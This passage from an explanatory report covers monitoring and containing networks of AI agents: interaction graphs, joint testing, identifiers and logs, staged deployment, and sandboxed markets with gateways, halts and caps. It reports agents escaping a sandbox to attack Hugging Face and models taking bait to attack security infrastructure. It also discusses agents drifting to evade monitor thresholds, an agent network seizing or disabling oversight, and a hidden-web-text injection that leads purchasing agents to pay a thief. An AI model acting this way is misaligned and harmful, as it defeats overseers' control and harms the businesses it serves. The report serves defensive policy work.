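The remaining indicator comes from a graph in which each agent is a point and a line joins any two agents that exchange work. Tomašev and colleagues would look for clusters of agents that exchange a lot of work with one another over a long period, which they call "intelligence cores". *DIG to Heal* (2026) describes how to build such a graph from the records of a run, including which message set off which action, without access to the agents' internal workings. A stable cluster isn't evidence of AGI on its own, since a company's invoicing agents would form one too. It matters more if the cluster also suddenly gets better at solving problems and gathers more resources.

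Moltbook doesn't seem to have had a core of this kind. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that influence there was short-lived and that no agents stayed central. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), 92.7% of agents dropped out within a 40-day window. High turnover can hide a lasting cluster, though, because an owner can delete an agent and start an identical copy under a new name.

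Some coordination may not show up in the messages between systems. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) argues that monitoring behaviour is often insufficient, and looks for coalitions in the models' internal representations, the numbers that a model computes as it works. This could be a useful second check, but outsiders rarely have access to these representations.

### Fifty agents and 19,600 groups of three

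Testing every possible group quickly becomes impractical. Fifty agents form

50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 pairs

and

50 × 49 × 48 ÷ 6 = 19,600 groups of three.

At one hour per test, testing every pair of 50 agents would take 51 days, and testing every group of three would take more than two years. There are another 230,300 groups of four. Many of the agents would have changed before the tests were finished.

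Random sampling works poorly if dangerous groups are rare. Suppose that 20 of the 19,600 groups of three can do something dangerous. A random sample of 300 groups would miss all 20 about 73% of the time. A tester would need to sample about 2,700 groups to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

It makes more sense to start with the groups that already work together. If each of the fifty agents exchanges work with four others, only 100 of the 1,225 pairs are in use. Testers can find these pairs from the graph of exchanges, then begin with the groups whose results are improving fastest. Tracking these trends would also suit a patchwork AGI that arrived gradually. But testers would learn about a dangerous combination only after it had started running.

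*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) describes a way to check some groups in advance. In its formal model, a group is unsafe exactly when its members' pooled capabilities include every capability in at least one dangerous set. Once somebody has listed the dangerous sets, a computer can quickly check a new group against the list without running the agents. For the payroll example, the list would include the pair "can report a team's average pay" and "can report who left the team", and the check would flag any group with both. The method suits permissions better than general abilities, because a company can write down the permissions it grants but nobody can list general abilities completely.

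### Why two separate passes are not enough

A regulator might hope to avoid joint tests by certifying each agent separately. Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, give an example that shows one problem with this. Two agents use different statistical models to assess loan applications. Each gets a score between 0 and 1 that combines accuracy, robustness to altered inputs and a measure of explainability. The agents score 0.913 and 0.906, and the score for the two together is the product:

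0.913 × 0.906 ≈ 0.827

If the pass mark were 0.90, each agent would pass but the combination would fail. These scores measure quality, so a combined score of 0.827 doesn't mean that the combination works 82.7% of the time.

The scores are also only estimates, and both come from the same 300 loan applications. If those applications happen to be unusually easy, both scores will be too high. Sokolov and colleagues estimate the correlation between the two scores at 0.712, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. The correlation leaves the combined score at 0.827 but makes it less certain:

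| Assumption about the two scores | 95% interval for the combined score |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.796 to 0.857 |
| Correlated, as measured | 0.787 to 0.867 |

Assuming independence makes the interval 23.6% too narrow. With a pass mark of 0.79, the combination would then appear to pass, but the correct, wider interval shows that the evidence is inconclusive.

Sokolov and colleagues describe this example, in which the two agents never interact, as a statistical illustration. They also simulated a system that checks an agent's action twice, beforehand to authorise it and afterwards to verify it. The correlation there was weaker, at 0.314, and assuming independence made the interval 11% too narrow.

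Correlation between the agents' failures is separate from correlation between their scores. As with handovers and voting, shared failures help when a job needs both agents but hurt when one agent backs up the other. If 91.3% and 90.6% really were success rates, an agent and its backup could both fail on up to 8.7% of jobs, compared with 0.8% if their failures were independent.

Multiplying two systems' scores cannot reveal a new ability, because multiplying two scores below 1 always gives a lower number. Two agents that each fail a hacking task might still complete it together, and only a test of the pair would show that. Even the result of a joint test should have an expiry date, as in the sample certificate from Sokolov and colleagues, which calls for a new measurement after ninety days.

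### Who can see what

The information needed for monitoring is split between several parties:

| Party | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests to the models it runs, including an agent's instructions, and the models' internal computation | The work of other companies' models |
| Platform where agents meet | Messages between its agents, whichever models they use | The agents' private instructions and their exchanges elsewhere |
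| Firm that deploys an agent | Its own agent's instructions, permissions and tool use | What happens inside another firm's agent |
| Public evaluator | Public activity, and whatever companies share or the law lets it demand | Most private exchanges |

Moltbook shows how limited an outsider's view can be, even of a public site. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) collected 51.7% of all posts from the site's first 12 days, but the instructions that configured each agent stayed hidden. The study therefore could not determine whether an agent's owner had told it to write a particular post.

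None of these parties could calculate all three network indicators alone. A platform could draw the graph of exchanges on its own site. The model providers could help establish which agents were copies of one another, and the deploying firms know which tasks their agents finished. Monitoring therefore depends on combining at least the relevant parts of these records.

### Identifiers, logs and incident reports

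Suppose one firm's Agent A asks another firm's Agent C for a company's revenue and gets the wrong figure. To trace the mistake, an investigator first needs to know which agent answered. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent a cryptographic identifier that others can't forge, and recording it in a central directory with the agent's verified legal owner. Agents created by other agents would also need identifiers. Reid and colleagues add that identifiers should distinguish between running copies, because a thousand copies with the same identifier would look like a single agent.

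Some payment systems already identify agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks recognise when an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase. Reid and colleagues report that the technical standards for agent identifiers are mature, but that the open internet has no widely trusted body to issue them. They compare the missing body to Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues the certificates websites use for secure connections. Cancelling an identifier is also difficult, because nobody can reliably notify everyone who might check it. Current systems therefore issue identifiers that expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

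The investigator also needs both firms' logs. Each firm can keep its own log and sign it cryptographically, which commits the firm to what it recorded but doesn't prove that the record is true. To expose later changes, each entry can include a *hash*, a short code calculated from the entry before it. If the second firm corrects the revenue figure in entry 40 to hide its mistake, the hash in entry 41 no longer matches. The firms should also attach the same job number to their entries, because their clocks may differ and a reply could appear to arrive before the request.

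An incident report lets others use what an investigation found. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report should contain after an attack on an agent. Their list includes the agent's tools and their versions, what it read from and wrote to memory, how much autonomy it had, which agents it was connected to, and how they delegated work. The report needs more than a single question and answer because the cause may lie many steps before the harm. Agents also choose tools and helpers as they work, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing.

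Pustozerova and colleagues focus on attacks, but say that a similar description could help when agents themselves cause an incident. Reports of near misses would also be useful, because a poisoned tool that one firm catches in time could still harm every other firm that uses it.

### What official bodies had in operation by late 2026

The European Union has two channels for reporting serious incidents. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report to the AI Office under the code of practice. Providers of high-risk systems report under a separate rule, which has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Pustozerova and colleagues. They normally report to national authorities, but a company that built both the system and the model inside it reports to the AI Office. After an incident involving several companies' agents, different authorities could therefore receive reports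 that each describe only part of what happened.

The AI Act also requires companies to log the activity of high-risk systems and keep the logs for at least six months. It doesn't specify how to record tool calls, changes to an agent's memory or delegation to other agents. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months may be too short when an attacker tampers with an agent gradually. The EU has also postponed the logging duty, along with other requirements for high-risk systems, so providers may have to report incidents before they have to keep the logs needed to explain them.

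The OECD's AI incident monitor documents incidents and hazards around the world. It helps show which harms are becoming more common, but it can't measure a capability that hasn't yet caused trouble.

The UK's AI Security Institute has come closer to monitoring a live network. It found that signs of AI authorship among tools on MCP servers rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later, according to Reid and colleagues. These figures track who writes the tools that agents share, but don't measure what groups of agents can do with them.

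None of these efforts tracks the indicators that Tomašev and colleagues propose. The operator of a marketplace could monitor the agents that trade on it, but the open internet has no such operator. Reid and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the infrastructure for this kind of monitoring in open networks "does not currently exist".

### Privacy, cost and forged identities

A central record of agents' messages would intrude on people's privacy and attract thieves. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even incident reports can leak private data and that attackers may target the reporting system itself. One compromise is to record only who exchanged work with whom, when and how much, and to leave the contents with each firm unless there is an incident. These records would be enough to find stable groups of agents, but not to judge how hard their tasks were. They would also still reveal some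 private information, since anyone who saw weekly exchanges with a cancer clinic could infer a lot about a patient without reading the messages.

Reading agents' transcripts is also expensive. The Hugging Face investigation used about $300 in computing credits per transcript, and at that rate analyzing 100,000 agents once would cost around $30 million. Routine monitoring could be much less detailed, but it would probably still have to rely on simple counts and reserve close reading for the few groups that stand out.

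Forged identities could distort even the simple counts. One operator could register hundreds of agents to look like a growing cluster, or spread a real cluster's work over short-lived names so that it never looked stable. Requiring a verified owner would make both tricks harder, though owners would lose their anonymity. But Reid and colleagues point out that a commercial platform can issue identifiers to its own agents, while people who run agents on their own computers have no comparable issuer. Monitoring based on identifiers would therefore work best for agents from established companies and could miss those whose owners have something to hide.

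### Indicators that agents learn to satisfy

Agents may also adapt to whatever a monitor measures. Suppose a monitor investigates any cluster that exchanges more than 1,000 messages an hour. If training rewards agents for finishing work without interruption, it may favour clusters that exchange 990, even if nobody intended to evade the monitor. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend hidden triggers that change over time, as in financial audits. This is sensible, but firms can't challenge hidden triggers, and the public can't judge whether they work. An independent body should at least be able to inspect the triggers and check how often they miss something.

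Developers can reduce the problem by keeping monitoring scores out of training, as Reid and colleagues suggest, because an agent trained on those scores would learn to satisfy the monitor. Agents could still drift into a shorthand that people can't read, because it is more efficient. A monitor could count such messages but would have much more trouble judging what they achieved.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or even a patchwork AGI, could take control of a central oversight system and disable it or use it as a weapon. Dividing the work among several independent bodies would reduce this danger, but it would split up the record again.

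### Is it enough to watch the strongest models?

A simpler policy would be to test the strongest single models thoroughly and ignore the networks. There is a good case for this, since most agents on sale run on a few companies' models, and teams of agents tend to add less as those models improve. The poor results of collaboration on Moltbook also support it. A government that could afford only one kind of testing should probably choose this one, provided it tested the models with good scaffolds.

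Moltbook's agents had no shared task, so their behavior is weak evidence of how agents with a shared task would behave. The Hugging Face attack suggests that tests of one agent can miss what many copies of it can do together. Tests of single models also can't detect dangers that come from combined permissions, as in the payroll example.

A limited budget is therefore best spent mostly on the strongest models and on combinations that companies plan to release. Large platforms could supply simple counts of which agents exchange work with each other, which would help testers choose a few live groups to examine more closely. If those groups began to outperform the best single agent by a wider margin, governments would have good reason to shift money from testing models to testing groups.

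## Staged deployment and limits on how systems connect

Tests of a combined system are useful only if someone can still act on bad results. Staged deployment makes this possible because developers release the system in steps, and each step depends on evidence from the last. A step can admit more users, add tools, grant permissions such as spending money, or let the system connect to more systems owned by others. Developers have mostly used stages to limit who can use a model, but for combined systems, what the model can connect to matters at least as much.

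### From GPT-2 to the restricted models of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that writes text, in stages in 2019. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only a small version with 124 million parameters. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers looked for misuse and studied how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it. Before releasing the full model, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI could have stopped at any stage, but it couldn't have withdrawn the versions it had already published, because anyone could keep a copy of the files.

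Developers kept the files for their strongest 2026 models private and instead granted access that they can widen in stages or withdraw. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, a defensive security group that includes Apple, Microsoft and Google, according to FoxxeLabs' *Google's Gemma 4 Open Models Challenge Anthropic's Gated Approach*. It is less clear what evidence would have persuaded Anthropic to widen that access.

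OpenAI published more about why it restricted GPT-6 Astra. In August, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) then confirmed that it had. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The framework allowed a release only if safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI judged that they did.

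Part of its evidence came from a test based on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and, as bait, included security infrastructure that they could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the public version's safeguards, went for the bait in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

That is a large improvement, but a model that never cheated in a test may still cheat occasionally. If there were 100 tests, a model that cheats 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of not cheating in any of them. At that rate, about 36 of the 1,200 agents that exchanged messages in July would cheat. *Path to Astra* also doesn't mention letting the agents in this test contact one another, and the July attack grew through such contact.

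OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, starting with some cybersecurity customers. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported that other paying customers would follow, but not people on the free or cheapest plans. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive work. In November, Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* on a further version of Astra, built to keep research on security flaws "in scope".

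Google moved faster with Gemini 4 Argon. On 30 September, it offered the model only to organisations in its Fairwind scheme, which Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes as a head start for defenders such as governments and healthcare providers. Google vetted these organisations, restricted access to approved teams and banned them from reselling or sharing it, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Developers and paying subscribers worldwide got access from 13 October, as Mynavi News' *Google、「Gemini 4 Argon」を一般公開* (2026) reported. At the same time, Google opened Fairwind to hundreds more partners, who get a version without the public model's restrictions on hacking.

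Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes the evidence Google presented at the wider release. In Google's own tests, Argon obeyed instructions hidden in web pages, code or emails only 0.7% of the time. Google also added a monitor that reads an agent's actions and reasoning as the agent works and can block it.

Thirteen days is a short time to learn how organisations use a new model. CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* describes Google as trying to regain ground on its rivals after months of delays. Google and OpenAI each set their own standard of evidence and judged whether they had met it, so an outsider can't easily tell whether a stage ended because the evidence was good or because the company wanted to launch.

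### Why staging one model can miss the danger

As the companies described them, none of these stages depended on which other firms' agents the model could work with. The closest thing to such a limit is the ban on sharing access to Argon, but it restricts who can use Argon, not which systems Argon can connect to.

An early trial shows how a model behaves with its developer's tools and its first users' systems. The danger may come from combining the model with another firm's product that none of those users has, or with one that does not exist yet. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber after Argon's general release, so no trial before that release could have tested the two together. Repeating the trial for every new product would be impractical.

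Downloadable models make this harder, because a developer can't recall one that turns out to be the missing part of a dangerous combination. Google, which restricted Argon, also publishes open models called Gemma 4. Ansari warns that users can also remove a model's built-in safeguards by training it further. Someone could then give the harmless-looking parts of a job to a closely guarded model and the parts it refuses to an unguarded one, and the guarded model's developer might see nothing wrong.

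Besides a model, an agent needs accounts, tools and usually money to do much in the world, and the businesses that provide these can grant access in stages. A bank can limit an agent to £50 a week, and a cloud company can ask for identification before it rents out computers, whichever model the agent runs on. Ansari finds that controls outside the model can survive even if someone retrains it. Of the 20 controls in the study, 15 rely on technology that large companies already use commercially.

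That count measures whether the technology exists, not whether it would withstand an attack. Ansari rates none of the 20 as adequate against a hostile government that runs its own models, and says the favourable ratings assume a cooperative company and users of limited skill. Checking a customer's identity is also harder when the customer is a program sending thousands of small requests than when it is a laboratory renting a data centre for months.

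Some actions, such as posting on the German wiki that OpenAI's agents used, don't require an account. Staged access therefore works best for things that somebody controls, such as payments, rented computers and company records. It does much less to limit what agents can do on the public web.

### A coding agent, a purchasing agent and a research agent

A small manufacturer of weather sensors, for example, might connect agents from three firms. The research agent reads suppliers' websites and reports on parts. The coding agent maintains the manufacturer's stock-control program, which contains a list of approved suppliers. The purchasing agent orders parts only from suppliers on that list. Once they are connected, a shortage can lead to an order without anyone at the manufacturer acting.

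A thief then sets up a website for a fake supplier. Hidden text on the page tells AI agents that the manufacturer's usual supplier has closed and that this company has taken over its orders. The research agent reports this as fact, the coding agent updates the list, and the purchasing agent pays the thief. The research agent had no power to spend money, and the purchasing agent followed its rule. All three firms could have carefully staged the release of their own products without discovering the problem.

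The manufacturer could have found it by connecting the agents in stages:

| Stage | Test | Reason to stop | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Each agent works alone | Each firm tests its own agent, including with hidden instructions | The agent breaks its rules too often | The firm that makes the agent |
| 2. The agents work together in a sandbox, with copied data and play money | The manufacturer plants fake suppliers on copied websites | Any play money reaches a fake supplier | The manufacturer |
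| 3. The agents use real data, but staff approve every order and program change | Staff record what they reject, and a manager slips in fake orders to check the staff | Staff approve a fake order, or an agent proposes a new supplier for no reason they can confirm | The manufacturer's finance manager |
| 4. The agents can spend up to £1,000 a week without approval | Staff match payments to deliveries | A payment has no delivery, or the supplier list changes unexpectedly | The finance manager, while the bank enforces the limit |
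| 5. The agents join a marketplace and deal with sellers' agents | The manufacturer and the marketplace operator repeat the sandbox test with some of those agents | The purchasing agent accepts terms that break its rules | Either the manufacturer or the operator can refuse |

The sandbox test has to be large. If the research agent obeys hidden instructions 0.7% of the time, as Argon did in Google's tests, and the coding and purchasing agents always act on its reports, a test with 50 fake pages has a 70% chance of finding no failures. The manufacturer would need about 430 pages to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Few small businesses would prepare that many, so the firms that make the agents should supply a ready-made set.

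The spending limit in stage 4 protects the manufacturer from a ruinous loss even if the earlier tests missed the flaw. If parts usually take three weeks to arrive, the thief could collect about £3,000 before staff notice that nothing has come.

This plan's weakness is that the manufacturer makes most of the decisions but knows the least about AI. Only the manufacturer can see all three agents at work, but any of the three firms could update its agent overnight and make the earlier results unreliable. The manufacturer should ask for notice of updates and retest the agents in the sandbox after each major one. The three firms may each have thousands of customers and could spot a pattern that a single customer would take for bad luck. Nothing obliges any of them to cooperate, since ordering sensor parts probably isn't a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act.

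Joining the marketplace is the biggest step, even though the manufacturer's agents may not have changed. Reid and colleagues distinguish deployments by how much common authority there is over the agents. When one organisation governs every agent, it can stop the whole system. When several organisations share a marketplace, each can stop only its own agents and depends on agreed rules for the rest. On the open internet, there may be no rules that everyone has agreed to. The manufacturer therefore loses some of its power to stop the system each time it lets its agents deal with a wider group.

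### Markets, gateways, halts and caps

The simplest way to prevent the theft is to stop the coding agent from editing the supplier list. This removes a connection and doesn't require a better model. Tomašev and colleagues propose applying the same principle to whole populations of agents.

The central proposal is a sandboxed market, where agents trade services in an environment separated from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. A completely sealed market would be the safest but couldn't do much useful work, so the preferred design has a limited number of openings that the operator defines, monitors and controls. Agents would get outside information through approved sources instead of browsing freely, and a person would check payments and messages to the outside world before they took effect.

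Inside the market, gateways would separate groups of agents. For example, an agent that runs code could send requests to an agent that reads databases only through a monitored, deliberately slow gateway. The sensor manufacturer could put a gateway between its research and coding agents that lets through only a part number, a price and a delivery date. This would block the thief's hidden message, but it would also block a true warning that the usual supplier's factory had burned down.

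Automatic halts work like the trading pauses that stock exchanges impose when prices fall too fast. If the monitor's indicators cross a limit, the market first raises fees or slows down the busiest agents. In an emergency, it pauses everything that isn't essential until someone works out what went wrong. Pausing one agent isn't enough if it has already passed work to others, so the operator has to keep track of every delegated task. Restarting also needs care, because the purchasing agent may pay twice if it was halted after paying but before recording the order.

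Caps limit how much computation a group of agents can use or how many new agents it can create. If every agent starts two more each hour, a single agent becomes three after an hour and 59,049 after ten. A cap of 100 would stop the growth during the fifth hour. Tomašev and colleagues want such limits to tighten automatically when a group gathers resources quickly or suddenly becomes much better at its tasks. But someone with 600 accounts could still run 60,000 agents, so the cap would work only if the operator could tell that the accounts had the same owner.

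They also suggest charging a tiny fee for each message between agents. At a tenth of a penny per message, the manufacturer's agents could exchange 200 messages a day for 20p. An agent that sent ten million messages to look for weaknesses would owe £10,000.

### What these limits would cost

Tomašev and colleagues accept that leakage is a basic problem for a sandboxed market. The market is valuable because agents inside it can affect the world outside, but every opening that allows this is also a possible way out. OpenAI couldn't keep its own agents apart in July, and a market with thousands of deliberate openings would be much harder to secure.

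Tighter controls also block useful work. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including long ones and ones with no obvious link to security. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review the action and let Astra continue, but when another program calls Astra directly, the task stops. This is a particular problem for combined systems, because another company's agent may be waiting for the result.

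Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careful companies may lose customers to competitors that skip them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest certificates that would let companies charge more for safer agents, although they admit that it isn't always possible to estimate the risks of a complex task in advance.

False alarms can take up most of human reviewers' time. If 100 tasks in every million are dangerous, a monitor that catches 95% of them and mistakenly stops 1% of harmless tasks will stop 95 dangerous tasks and 9,999 harmless ones. Checking them all at five minutes each takes about 840 hours, and fewer than one in a hundred turns out to be dangerous. Even conscientious people start to approve such cases without looking closely. Tomašev and colleagues add that a highly capable group of agents might deliberately overwhelm or manipulate its reviewers. A more accurate monitor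 would help more than extra staff, since halving the false alarms nearly halves the work and makes each alarm more likely to be real.

The operator of the market may also misuse its position, even if nobody seizes control of it. If it sells agents of its own, it could slow down a rival's and call this a safety measure. If it earns a fee on every transaction, it loses money whenever it orders a halt, so it may wait too long to order one. Tomašev and colleagues want several independent bodies to have the authority to intervene. One arrangement would let any of these bodies order a short pause but require a majority to extend it, so no single body could prevent a halt or keep the market closed.

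### Which limits people have tried

Simple versions of all four limits are already in use, mostly by companies within their own systems. Versions that would cover a whole network are proposals, and Tomašev and colleagues wrote that many of their measures had yet to be fully developed in practice.

| Limit | What people already use | What Tomašev and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Developers test their own agents in sandboxes, and OpenAI's agents got round theirs in July | A market for many firms' agents with few, controlled openings |
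| Gateway | Companies filter traffic between parts of their own computer networks | Monitored gateways between groups of agents |
| Automatic halt | OpenAI and Google use monitors that can stop an individual agent's task | A pause across the whole market |
| Cap | Banks limit spending, and AI companies limit how many requests an account can send | Limits that tighten as a group becomes more capable |

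The simple versions provide only limited evidence about the proposals. OpenAI can stop an Astra task because it runs the model. A market-wide halt would have to work on agents from competing companies, which may disagree about whether there is an emergency. A stock exchange can pause all its trading because every trade goes through its computers, but agents that can also reach one another by email or through a public website could carry on during a halt.

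Researchers are still working on these problems, and in June 2026 Google DeepMind and its partners offered $10 million for research on the safety of systems with many agents. Tomašev and colleagues recommend first building and testing several small markets for narrow uses that people can control. Ordering standard parts would be a good first use because the losses would be small and buyers can check what arrives. A trial could measure how often gateways block useful messages and how many halts are false alarms. It would be a much weaker test of whether the limits could contain agents as capable and persistent as those that attacked Hugging Face.
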